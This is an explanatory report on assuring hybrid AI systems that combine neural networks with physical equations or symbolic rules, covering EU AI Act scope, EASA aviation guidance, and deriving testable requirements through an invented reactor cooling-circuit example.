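# Assuring hybrid AI systems that combine neural networks with physical models or symbolic knowledge

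## What hybrid AI is and what trust requires of it

Hybrid AI combines a learned model, today usually a neural network, with knowledge that people wrote down beforehand. That knowledge may be a physical model, which consists of equations and parameters that describe how a real process behaves. Or it may be symbolic knowledge, which consists of facts, rules and definitions in a knowledge base, and a program called a reasoner draws conclusions from them. Engineers use such combinations mostly where a wrong output can do physical harm and records of the dangerous cases are scarce.

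Definitions of hybrid AI vary. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, applied the term to any combination of machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods and statistical methods, and included generative AI built on large language models. That list does not include physical equations. Thales, a French aerospace and defence group, takes a wider view of knowledge. Its *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* gives physical equations and geometric properties as examples of what a knowledge base can hold. The wider view is the useful one for assurance, the planned work that produces evidence that a system meets its requirements, because an assessor can check an equation or a rule separately from the network. A language model on its own has no such separate component to check.

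In hybrids that use physical models, the equations usually describe the part of the process that science understands, and the network supplies the rest. Samadi and Schuppert (2026), in *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a bioreactor, a tank in which cells grow. Mass balances account for the material that goes in, comes out and turns into something else. Nobody can derive the cells' growth rate from first principles, so a learned model estimates it and passes it to the equations. In another common arrangement, the physical model makes a complete prediction and the network adds a correction. The coupling is where and how the two parts influence each other, and much of the assurance work concerns it.

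Hybrids of this family are already used on a large scale. In 2025 India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare texted about 38 million farmers forecasts of when the monsoon rains would begin where they live, which bears on when to plant. The forecasts were based partly on NeuralGCM, a Google Research model that combines physics-based modelling with machine learning (Graham and Hoyer, 2025, *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions*). The research team blended NeuralGCM with a second AI model, the European weather centre's AIFS, and with historical rainfall records, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI models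 and one conventional model with the historical average. In India's core monsoon zone, most of the models were about two days closer to the true date than the average was, for forecasts up to 15 days ahead, but none was best on every measure and in every region. The case does not establish that the physics inside NeuralGCM made the forecasts better.

The other family is called neuro-symbolic AI. Typically, a network turns raw data into true-or-false statements about the situation, such as "valve A is open", and a symbolic reasoner applies rules to them. These statements are called predicates, and linking sensor data to them is called grounding. The combination is attractive because each half is strong where the other is weak. *Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Models for Ethical AI in Risk-Sensitive Domains* (2025) describes networks as accurate on images and sensor streams but opaque, and symbolic systems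 as inspectable but rigid, dependent on hand-curated knowledge and poor at handling noise.

Examples of systems in service are harder to find. *GURU* (2026) presents a neuro-symbolic system of software agents for mission-critical engineering and operations, in which the AI searches for a safe action and validated physics determines which actions are safe. It is a published research system with an intended use, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast that millions of people received. In *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) judge that current neuro-symbolic models often lack the speed and robustness that control systems and robots need.

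### An invented example: the cooling circuit

A small plant makes the parts easier to keep apart. The plant and all its numbers are invented. A pump drives water past a reactor vessel to carry off its heat, and five components watch over the circuit:

- A heat balance predicts the temperature at which the water will leave the vessel once conditions settle. The vessel gives off 420 kilowatts, 5 kilograms of water pass it every second, and each kilogram takes up 4.2 kilojoules for every degree it warms. The water therefore warms by 420 / (5 × 4.2) = 20 °C. If it enters at 40 °C, it should leave at 60 °C.
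- A correction network adds what the balance leaves out, such as the heat of the pump. Past records show water leaving at about 62 °C under these conditions, so the network has learned to add 2 °C. Its structure limits any correction to 5 °C up or down.
- An image network reads the positions of two hand-operated valves from camera pictures. Valve A lets cooling water in; valve B opens a bypass through which water skips the vessel.
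- Restart rules apply after a shutdown. The reasoner permits a restart only if valve A is open, valve B is closed and the corrected prediction for the running plant lies below 70 °C.
- A guard, a separate component that can block or replace the system's outputs, trips when the predicted or the measured water temperature reaches 90 °C. The trip shuts off the vessel's heating and opens an emergency water supply. That safe state is the fallback.

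The heat balance and its correction network form a physical hybrid, while the image network and the restart rules form a neuro-symbolic one. The rule about 70 °C connects them by using a value from the physical hybrid as a condition in the neuro-symbolic one.

### Where knowledge can enter

*Informed Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of ways to bring knowledge into learning, defines its subject as learning from both data and prior knowledge, where the knowledge exists separately from the data and enters the process explicitly. It divides the process into the training data, the set of models the learner could produce, the learning algorithm, and the trained model. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) describes how knowledge enters at each stage. Engineers can use knowledge to produce extra training data, for instance by simulating overheating that nobody would stage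 in a real plant. This can help a network considerably, but it guarantees nothing about the outputs. At the other three stages, knowledge acts as a soft constraint, a hard constraint or a guard, and what an assessor may conclude differs sharply among these.

Engineers impose a soft constraint during training by adding a penalty for violating the law to the score that training is designed to reduce. In the cooling circuit, they might penalise corrections that imply heat with no source. The trained network will then tend to satisfy the law on cases like those it trained on, but it may still violate it, because training can trade a small violation for a closer fit to the data. The evidence an assessor can ask for is therefore a measurement of how often, and by how much, the outputs violate the law on new cases. Samadi and Schuppert object to leaving hard physical laws to the part of a model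 that depends on data, because enforcement would then vary with sample size, whereas the law does not. They accept that treatment for empirical regularities, whose strength may properly depend on the evidence.

A hard constraint is built into the structure of the model. With the 5 °C limit, for example, the network cannot produce a larger correction, whatever its training or input. Engineers can prove this from the structure without testing any cases, provided that the software implements the structure correctly. The proof shows only that the limit holds, not that the correction is accurate. Corrections of +5 and −5 °C are both within the limit, and at most one of them is right. A hard constraint can also be wrong about the physical system. If scale in the pipes came to add 8 °C, the network would still correct by at most 5 °C, however much data showed that a larger correction was needed.

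A guard keeps the knowledge outside the model and uses it to check each output during operation. Its designers don't need to understand the network, which explains much of its appeal. *GURU* cites aviation frameworks and spacecraft literature that place the learned component behind an independently designed monitor and keep a human overseeing it. The guard guarantees that no output that fails the check takes effect, provided that the guard works, receives true inputs and acts in time, and that the fallback is safe. The guard can easily lose its independence, however. If it and the correction network rely on the same thermometer, drift in that thermometer can mislead both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats two components meant to protect against each other's faults. The guard also does nothing about wrong outputs that pass its check, such as a prediction that is below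 90 °C but far from the true value.

### Trust as requirements that someone can test

Thales points out that trustworthiness has no unit and no reference quantity to compare it with. Engineers therefore break it into properties they can measure or check, and set a requirement for each. How much evidence a property needs depends on what is at stake. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA asks that the effort match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system.

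EASA, following older aviation practice, defines reliability as the probability that an item performs a required function, under specified conditions and for a specified period, without failure. This becomes testable once every term has a value. For the restart function, the requirement might be at most one wrongly permitted restart in 10,000 requests, over a year, under listed conditions. Unlike a pump, which fails by chance because it wears, a network whose parameters no longer change will normally misread the same picture in the same way every time. How often it fails depends on which pictures it receives, so a reliability figure for a learned component holds only for a stated mix of situations.

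Engineers document this mix in the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions for which they design and assure a component. EASA's definition includes the operating parameters, the range and distribution of each, and the dependencies between them. For the correction network, the ODD might allow a water flow of 3 to 6 kilograms per second and an inlet temperature of 10 to 45 °C, but require a flow of at least 4 kilograms per second whenever the inlet is above 35 °C. For the image network, it would specify lighting and camera angle. The equations and rules in a hybrid also have limits. This heat balance holds for liquid water and a known heat output, and the restart rules hold for a plant with these two valves. The combination deserves trust only where all the ranges overlap, and a large training set does not widen the range of an equation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based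 Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA makes the ODD central but gives developers no further guidance on how to define one.

Security means that the system's information stays confidential, unaltered, authentic and available. A tester can take the role of an attacker and check, for example, whether someone with access to the valve but not the computer can make the image network report the valve as open by putting a sticker on it, or whether someone with an ordinary maintenance account can raise the 70 °C value in the restart rule. The requirement then states which of these attempts must fail, and how often. Security overlaps with reliability because, as Thales observes, a changed input that leads to a wrong output may come from an attacker or from unexpected natural conditions.

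EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. The suitable level of detail depends on who needs the explanation. When the system refuses a restart, the operator needs to know which condition failed, while an accident investigator needs the picture, the predicate, the version of the rules and the temperature. To test whether operators understand the explanation, a requirement could be that 19 of 20 trained operators correctly name the failed condition within 30 seconds. A separate test is needed to check whether the explanation is true. For example, if the explanation for a refusal is that valve B is open, closing it with all other conditions met should change the answer.

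### Why knowledge has a life cycle

Like data, the written part of a hybrid needs management throughout its life. The conservation of energy does not change, but the heat balance also contains the specific heat of water, 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree. If the plant's owner adds antifreeze and this figure drops to 3.5, the mixture warms by 24 °C instead of 20 and, with the pump's contribution, leaves at about 66 °C. The system still predicts 62 °C, although no software has failed and every parameter listed in the ODD is within its range. EASA calls such a case a novelty, meaning data that lies inside the ODD only because the ODD lacks a parameter, here the composition of the coolant.

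Rules become outdated in the same way, for instance when the plant gains a third valve. *AI Engineering for Trust by Design*, a 2024 paper by Meyer-Vitali from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes explicit models as true within a given context and adds that a change of context may require a change of rules. So someone has to obtain each piece of knowledge from a source, write it down, check it, release it in a numbered version, revise it when the plant changes and eventually withdraw it.

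In a hybrid, these steps also tie knowledge to data. For example, the engineers might notice the error after the antifreeze was added and retrain the correction network on new records. The network now adds its maximum correction, 5 °C, which raises the prediction to 65 °C. Later a colleague corrects the heat balance, which now gives 64 °C, but doesn't retrain the network. The prediction becomes 69 °C against a true 66 °C, because the system counts part of the antifreeze's effect twice. Each change was an improvement by itself, but the new heat balance should never have run with a network trained against the old one.

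### The claim for hybrids and the counterclaim

Advocates expect hybrids to need less data, produce fewer absurd outputs and reason in a way that people can follow. Hybrids should need less data because the correction network only has to learn a few degrees of difference from the heat balance, whereas a network on its own would have to learn the whole relation between heat, flow and temperature. Cunha and colleagues argue that physical laws and symbolic structure shrink the set of models that training has to explore, and that physics matters most outside familiar conditions, where models based on data alone do consistently worse. A network without physics could output 400 °C for an unusual input, whereas the circuit's prediction always stays within 5 °C of the heat balance. If a refusal cites valve B, an operator can go and check that valve. Meyer-Vitali likewise expects explicit knowledge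 to steer learning towards better generalisation, robustness and interpretability.

The counterclaim is that a hybrid has two sources of error and a new interface between them. The equations and rules may be wrong, which is easy to overlook because they look authoritative. Samadi and Schuppert, who favour hybrids, observe that the field has paid comparatively little attention to uncertainty in the mechanistic part. In a case study with noisy labels, they found that models varied more in accuracy on unseen data when they violated the known structure more and their learned part was more uncertain. When the structure of the problem shifted, test accuracy revealed the change only afterwards. The interface adds failures that belong to neither part. For example, if the system misreads a valve and then applies a correct rule, it makes a wrong decision but still gives a readable justification.

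One faulty instrument can make the cooling circuit fail in a similar way. Suppose the flow meter reads 5 kilograms per second and the true flow is 2.5. After a restart the water would warm by 40 °C and leave at about 82 °C. The heat balance uses the meter reading, so it still gives 60 °C. The network can raise that to 65 °C at most, which satisfies the restart rule's requirement of less than 70 °C. The guard does not trip, because 82 °C is below its 90 °C limit. The learned part, the equation, the rule and the guard have all met their specifications. A purely learned model that relied on the same meter might have made the same mistake, so the example does not count against hybrids as such, but it does affect how to test them. Thales lists interface tests, simulated scenarios and stress tests in addition to separate checks on the learned and symbolic components. Only a test of the whole chain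 would reveal a fault like the wrong flow reading.

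## Deciding which rules apply and writing the requirements

Testing the whole chain requires defining what it must achieve. Some of these requirements come from laws and standards, most of which regulators wrote for either conventional software or neural networks. Developers of a hybrid system therefore have to work out which rules apply to each part, then write their own requirements for whatever the rules don't cover.

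### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies only to systems that meet its definition of an AI system. Such a system works with some independence from people and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It may keep learning after release but does not have to. The inference requirement is the important part for hybrids. Recital 12, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, lists two kinds of technique that enable inference: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which infer from knowledge that people have encoded. It also excludes systems that only execute rules that people defined.

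Software built on written rules can thus count as AI or not. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list knowledge bases, inference engines and expert systems among the AI techniques, and give the example of early medical expert systems, which held doctors' knowledge and drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms. Database filters and ordinary spreadsheets don't count, because they follow fixed instructions without learning or reasoning. The examples don't settle every case. The guidelines later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the medical systems counted as AI. They also warn against applying the definition mechanically. The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission said when it released the first version in February 2025 (European Commission, *The Commission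 publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, 2025). Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

In the invented cooling circuit, the restart rules are a fixed check of three conditions that engineers wrote down, so on their own they would probably fall outside the Act. If the reasoner instead used a map of the plant's pipes to work out every route by which water could skip the vessel, it would reach conclusions that nobody had written down, and it would probably count as AI even without a neural network. Whether the rules alone count as AI hardly matters for the circuit as built, because its image network learned from data, which is enough to bring the restart function under the definition.

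The Commission writes that a physics-based system "may be excluded" from the definition if it uses machine learning only to accelerate an established simulation, or to estimate parameters that then go into established physics models. Its example is a weather model in which learned components approximate cloud processes or turbulence so that forecasts run faster. The Commission reasons that such systems do not go beyond "basic data processing", and it treats long-established use as one sign of this. Any automatic adjustment must also serve computational performance and must not change how the system makes decisions.

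It is unclear how far this exemption reaches. The circuit's correction network adds 2 °C to the result of the heat balance. The engineers could instead have had it estimate the missing heat, 42 kilowatts, and put that into the equation. This would give (420 + 42) / (5 × 4.2) = 22 °C of warming, and so the same 62 °C at the outlet. Only the second design estimates a parameter and feeds it into a physics model, which is close to the Commission's wording. Yet both designs give identical predictions, which help to decide whether the vessel restarts, and neither makes an existing calculation faster. An owner would therefore have a weak case for relying on the exemption. Relying on it would not improve safety either, because a wrong estimate of 42 kilowatts does as much harm however the law classifies the program that produced it.

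Meeting the definition brings few duties by itself. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The demanding duties apply to high-risk systems, which are broadly safety components of products that already need independent assessment under listed EU product laws, and systems for uses on a separate list, such as operating critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed these duties. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Council gave its final approval to the changes in June 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that they entered into force on 27 July and that the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products. The Commission's guidelines predate the change and still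 give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for the lighter treatment of systems already on the market, so anyone relying on that treatment should check the amended Act.

### Aviation, where the rules are furthest along

For civil aviation, Article 108 of the AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA is now turning the Act's high-risk requirements into separate aviation rules. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) had already included hybrid AI in the agency's plans, on the grounds that aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants away from pure learning and towards a renewed form of knowledge-based AI.

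EASA's draft rules cover fewer kinds of AI than it plans to regulate. Its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, was published on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on trustworthiness that respond to the high-risk chapter of the Act. It covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which a model looks for patterns without labels. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that later work will cover knowledge-based, hybrid and generative systems, as well as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general framework to each field of aviation. As of 10 September 2026, EASA had not published it or responded to comments on the first proposal, whose comment period closed in March (Ryan (2026),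 in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI and invited comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. A concept paper is not law, but it shows what the agency is likely to ask for. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a June essay on the paper's opening chapters, EASA counts a system as knowledge-based AI if an inference engine derives conclusions from a knowledge base. This excludes conventional programs in which a programmer wrote, and can trace, every rule. The essay also describes hybrids as in scope. Because this is a second-hand account of a draft, a project should treat that boundary as provisional.

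Applicants with hybrid systems need requirements before the rules are settled, so authorities use special conditions, which are requirements for a particular project or kind of system that the ordinary certification specifications do not adequately cover. EASA was already using its concept papers this way in 2023. The UK CAA takes the same approach in its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, reasoning that the specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover data-driven learning. Industry is also working on a common process standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that the standard was still listed as a draft on 2 October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December.

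Thales, which co-chairs the European group working on that standard, divides symbolic AI into two groups. The first includes rule-based decision systems, deterministic logic and simple expert systems of the kind that already monitor the health of equipment. Engineers have qualified and certified such systems under existing standards and can continue to do so. The second includes advanced reasoning engines, layered ontologies (structured sets of definitions that build on one another) and logic programs that plan or adapt. Thales argues that these need a new process, with a separate stage for engineering the knowledge and the reasoning before anyone writes the final software. Verification then combines simulated scenarios with formal methods, which prove properties mathematically.

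Each part of a hybrid system needs two separate decisions on record: whether a law on AI applies to it, and whether an established engineering standard can show that it works. The answer to one doesn't settle the other. A small expert system for equipment health may well be AI under the Commission's guidelines, even though existing software standards handle it well. A learned component that speeds up a simulation may fall outside the AI Act but still need a great deal of new evidence, because the software standards have no method for checking what a network has learned.

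In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes a similar approach to AI that engineers use as a tool and do not install in the aircraft. The tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on the outputs without that check, the tool would need qualification to match the risk. The Commission's exemption depends instead on what the network does inside the calculation, so a learned simulator could fall outside the Act and still need qualification as a tool.

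#### Assurance levels

The amount of evidence an authority wants depends mostly on criticality, meaning the harm a failure could do. Aviation rates this with a development assurance level (DAL), from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic down to E for those whose failure has no effect on safety. A higher level means more rigorous development and more independent checking. Air traffic management has a similar scale for software, and EASA's 2024 concept paper also scales its machine learning objectives to risk. Process plants like the one in the example would use the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, which deals with protective functions that must work when needed.

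*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have so far shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance only up to DAL C, the middle of the aviation scale, and only for selected applications such as recognising runway signs. It also cites a review of certification methods, which found that formal verification, monitoring in operation and restrictions on architecture each meet only some of the objectives, and that none is enough alone at every level. These limits favour hybrids in which the most critical function rests on a part that engineers can verify conventionally and the learned part has a lower level. In the cooling circuit, the guard's trip at 90 °C would carry the higher level, but only if it does not depend on the components it protects against.

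The June draft would also let an applicant earn a lower assurance level. Under the "net safety benefit" described in *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the level required of an AI system could fall by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the level below a fixed floor. Certification has traditionally counted only the harm a system might do, so it makes some sense to also count the accidents it prevents. But the problem is that the applicant has to show the benefit before the system has much service experience, and is then allowed to supply less evidence about its faults. According to the essay, EASA would address this by having a dedicated board judge each claim and by allowing "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside the real operation and collects data.

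### Nuclear power, cars and industrial plant

Sectors other than aviation offer less guidance. For nuclear power, *GURU* reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2024 gap assessment expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles and lists failure modes such as opacity, rare inputs and the absence of a test oracle (an independent way to know the right answer). A gap assessment identifies where existing rules fall short but imposes no duties. In 2026 the regulator also proposed Part 57, a rule for microreactors that anticipates autonomous operation. According to *GURU*, these documents and those from aviation and spaceflight agree on five requirements: a validated reference that makes the decision, an independent check on every consequential action, explicit handling of unfamiliar inputs, a human who can override, and a documented life cycle. This interpretation is plausible,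 but the company behind the paper sells a system designed this way, and the paper concedes that the sources do not form a single certification regime.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from 2024, covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. In the same year, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety in general. As a technical report, it informs engineers but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO 22440, was still a draft in June 2026, when ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, listed it in workshop slides. The draft has an annex on classifying and qualifying AI tools. All three titles refer to AI in general, so the builder of a hybrid system should check whether each clause written for trained models also fits an equation or a rule.

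### From intended function to a number

No current rule supplies a complete set of requirements for a system like the cooling circuit, so the engineers have to derive them. EASA's conference paper gives a usable list of questions to start from, including what decision the system may influence, what nobody should use it for, and whether the evidence covers abnormal as well as normal conditions. For the invented circuit, the intended function could be to permit or refuse a restart of the vessel's heating when the operator asks for one after a shutdown. The excluded use could be the first start after work on the pipes, since the system's rules refer to only two valves and a fitter may have added a third.

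The statement should also define the operator's role. EASA sorts AI by level. At Level 1 it assists a person who decides, at Level 2 it decides or acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may run with little or no human intervention in real time. If the operator treats the system's output as advice and can restart the plant anyway, the restart function resembles Level 1. If the plant cannot restart unless the system allows it, the function is closer to Level 2, and a wrong refusal becomes an operational problem. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. An operator who has no other view of valve B would have little chance of noticing that the system had misread the picture.

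The next step is to define the operational design domain (ODD). The German Aerospace Center's *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* starts with a concept of operations, which describes who uses the system and how, and with the conditions in which the whole system operates. It then breaks the function into smaller functions and derives the learned component's ODD from them. Thales adds that engineers should also look at the data they have and reconcile it with the derived ODD. In the circuit, the concept of operations might require restarts at night. If every training picture shows the valves by day, the engineers must either collect night pictures or exclude night restarts from the ODD.

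The ODD has to include conditions in which a restart should be refused, as well as those in which it is allowed. The first section's ODD for the correction network permits an inlet temperature of 45 °C as long as the flow is at least 4 kilograms per second. At 45 °C and 4 kilograms per second, the water warms by 420 / (4 × 4.2) = 25 °C and the heat balance gives 70 °C. Any positive correction then takes the prediction over the limit, so the correct answer is to refuse the restart. The tests have to include such cases too, because a system tested only well below the limit will rarely have had to refuse a restart.

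Criticality then determines the target. Suppose the vessel's seals are damaged if the water settles above 75 °C. The guard trips only at 90 °C, so it does not prevent this damage. A restart is wrongly permitted if valve A is not open, valve B is not closed, or the water would settle above 75 °C. The owner decides to accept at most one wrongly permitted restart in 10,000 requests. At 50 requests a year, that is at most one in 200 years on average. Other owners might choose a different number, but they need one to work out how good each component has to be.

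### Dividing the target among the parts

With conventional software, engineers break a requirement down until they can trace each piece of code to the requirement it serves. EASA notes that the behaviour of learned systems may be hard to describe fully in this way. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the agency therefore treats the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. Under this approach, the applicant shows that the component performs adequately throughout those conditions, without tracing each output to a rule. A hybrid needs the proxy only for its learned parts. Engineers can still trace the heat balance and the restart rules line by line, which helps when they divide up a target.

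One wrong permission in 10,000 requests equals 10 in 100,000. The engineers divide these 10 among the ways a wrong permission can arise. For each way, they also estimate how often the dangerous situation occurs, because a component can fail dangerously only in that situation. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Cause of a wrong permission | Share per 100,000 requests | How often the situation arises | Permitted failures when it does |
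|---|---|---|---|
| The image network misses a wrongly set valve | 5 | 1 in 50 requests | 1 in 400 |
| The prediction is too low although the readings are right | 2 | 1 in 100 requests | 1 in 500 |
| Nobody notices a wrong flow reading | 3 | 3 in 1,000 requests | 1 in 100 |
| The reasoner applies the rules wrongly | 0 | any request | none |

In the first row, a valve is wrongly set in 1 of 50 requests. If the network misses 1 in 400 of those, a miss occurs in 1 of 20,000 requests, or 5 in 100,000. The 1 in 400 figure applies only to wrongly set valves. An accuracy figure for all pictures would be misleading, because a network that always reported the valves as correctly set would be right in 98 percent of requests but miss every dangerous setting.

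For the second row, the engineers count only requests in which the prediction lies between 65 and 70 °C. A lower prediction would matter only if it were more than 10 °C too low, and they have ruled out errors that large unless an instrument fails. In the third row, they give the interface its own share and assume, pessimistically, that every unnoticed wrong flow reading leads to a wrong permission.

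The rules get no share of the allowed failure rate, because they do not fail at random. A wrong rule gives the same wrong answer whenever its conditions occur, and a tester can find it by trying the combinations of conditions. Aviation treats software design errors in much the same way, requiring a degree of rigour that depends on the assurance level instead of assigning the errors a failure rate.

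Adding the shares is safe even if the failures are related, because the chance that at least one failure occurs can never exceed the sum of their separate chances. But an engineer who multiplies the network's failure rate by the guard's to claim that both will almost never fail together is assuming that they fail independently, and needs evidence for that.

The temperature prediction also needs a limit in degrees. Thales suggests that safety objectives should cap the worst credible error of an AI algorithm. In the circuit, the rule's refusal threshold is 70 °C and damage begins above 75 °C, so all the errors together may total at most 5 °C. If the flow meter can read 5 percent too high, it may show 3.15 kilograms per second when the true flow is 3. The heat balance then predicts a warming of 31.7 °C instead of 33.3 °C, which is 1.6 °C too low. At 5 kilograms per second, the same meter error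 would lower the prediction by only about 1 °C, so the engineers have to calculate the effect at the lowest flow in the ODD. The inlet thermometer may add another 0.5 °C of error, which leaves 2.9 °C for the heat balance and its correction network together. The engineers set their limit at 2.5 °C to leave a margin.

### Four requirements that someone can test

The division leads to one requirement for each row of the table:

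1. When valve A is not fully open or valve B is not fully closed, and the light and camera angle are within the ODD, the image network shall report both valves as correctly set in at most 1 of 400 cases.
2. When the corrected prediction lies between 65 and 70 °C and uses readings from calibrated reference instruments, the water shall settle no more than 2.5 °C above it in at least 499 of 500 cases.
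3. Each of the three restart conditions can be true, false or unknown, which makes 27 combinations. The reasoner shall permit a restart only in the one where all three are true, and shall refuse in the other 26.
4. When the flow reading differs from the true flow by more than 5 percent, the system shall refuse the restart in at least 99 of 100 cases.

A tester can check the third requirement completely in a few seconds. Passing shows that the program does what the engineers intended, but only someone who knows the pipes can judge whether the three conditions are the right ones for this plant.

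The planned design cannot meet the fourth requirement. The circuit has one flow meter and no other source of information about the flow, so the system could not detect a faulty meter like the one in the first section. The engineers must add a way to check the meter, perhaps a second meter of a different type or a comparison with the power that the pump draws.

All the numerical limits restrict unsafe errors. An image network that reported a wrongly set valve in every picture would satisfy the first requirement and make the plant useless. The full list therefore also needs a limit on wrong refusals, for instance 1 in 100 requests in which everything is in order. Operators who are wrongly refused too often will look for a way around the system.

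Early specifications often contain requirements such as "The system shall recognise valve positions reliably under normal conditions and behave safely in case of doubt." No test could prove that a system fails this requirement, because its terms are too vague. It sets no number for "reliably", and "normal conditions" could include or exclude a wet lens. "Doubt" might mean a low score from the network or a disagreement between two pictures, and "behave safely" could mean refusing the restart or only warning the operator. Two competent testers could run the same trial and correctly report opposite results.

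Whether a limit is sound depends on the estimate beside it in the table. If a new maintenance routine meant that a valve was wrongly set in 1 of 10 requests instead of 1 of 50, the image network would have to miss no more than 1 in 2,000 to stay within its share, even though the network itself had not changed. The stricter limit would also require far more test pictures. The engineers should record the estimates with the requirements, and the plant should count how often its valves are actually wrongly set.

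## Controlling data and knowledge through the life cycle

The estimates behind the requirements, such as how often a valve is wrongly set, are knowledge about the plant and need the same control as the rules, physical parameters and training data. EASA counts configuration control as part of AI assurance. With this control, the developer can state at any time which version of each item is in use and what depends on it. EASA also suggests that authorities ask applicants how they selected, labelled and protected their datasets, but it lists no similar question about rules or equations, so the developer of a hybrid system has to add one.

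### The W-shaped process

Engineers traditionally draw the development of a safety-critical system as a V. The left arm goes down from requirements to detailed design, and the right arm goes up through tests, each of which checks the work at the same level on the left. Machine learning doesn't fit the V well, because the system's behaviour comes from training rather than from a design written beforehand. In 2020 a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software, proposed a W instead. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps of the W. In the version that Thales uses, the first V takes place on the development computers and ends with a verified model. That model is the design for the second V, in which engineers implement it as software or electronics on the target machine.

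The W begins with the AI part's requirements and ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* proposes that developers record in tables the operating domain of the whole system and the ODD of the learned part. A trial on pyCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks, produced a more detailed ODD than others had defined for the same use. In a hybrid, developers must also decide at this point which requirements the network will meet and which the written knowledge will meet.

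In the next step, data management, the team collects and labels data and divides them into sets for training, for choosing among candidate models (validation) and for the final test. For a hybrid system, the team also builds the knowledge base in this step, because data and knowledge need the same vocabulary. Suppose the people labeling pictures of valve A in the invented cooling circuit mark it as open once its handle is past halfway, but the author of the restart rule meant fully open. The system will then permit restarts with a partly open valve, even though the labels and the rule are each correct by their own definition. The labels and the rule therefore have to use one written definition of "open".

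Before training, the team chooses the measures of success, the kinds of model to try and the software environment. For hybrids, Thales adds to this list the integration points, where knowledge feeds into the network or the network feeds into the reasoning. For the correction network, that means naming the exact version of the heat balance whose errors it will learn. The team then trains models in rounds until it finds the one that does best on the validation data.

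The first V ends with a test on data not used in training. Cima and colleagues warn that testing several models on this data needs careful control, since it can invalidate the estimate of how the chosen model will perform on new cases. Changes to knowledge need the same control. If an engineer studies the failures on the test pictures and then rewrites a rule, those pictures can no longer serve as an independent test, just as if the engineer had retrained the network.

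In the second V, engineers often have to convert the network for the target machine, so they repeat the tests there and measure running time and memory use. Knowledge may need conversion too. In *Hybrid MKNF for Aeronautics Applications*, Raveendran Nair Sheela, De Grancey and colleagues (2026) discuss an assistant that would compare flight plans with official notices about closed runways and other hazards. The reasoner they tried needed a great deal of memory for large knowledge bases, so they propose translating the knowledge into a program offline and loading only that program onto the live system. Because the experts reviewed the original text rather than the program, a developer who does this should put the same questions to both versions and compare the answers.

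Before the W-shaped process ends, an independent checker verifies that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data meet the requirements. In a hybrid system, the checker should also confirm that the target machine holds the approved version of every rule and parameter. The last step is to test the whole system against its original requirements.

### Writing knowledge down so that others can check it

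Knowledge about a plant comes from drawings, handbooks, measurements and experienced operators. Whoever writes it down should record more than the bare statement. For the specific heat in the invented circuit, the entry might contain:

- **Statement:** each kilogram of coolant takes up 4.2 kilojoules per degree.
- **Valid for:** liquid water without additives.
- **Source:** a handbook of water properties and a laboratory sample from the circuit.
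- **Used by:** the heat balance, and through it the correction network and the restart rule.
- **Owner:** the process engineer, who reviews the entry whenever the coolant changes.

If someone orders antifreeze, the entry shows that the value no longer applies and which components to check. Without the validity line, 4.2 would be a constant in the code that nobody would have a reason to look at.

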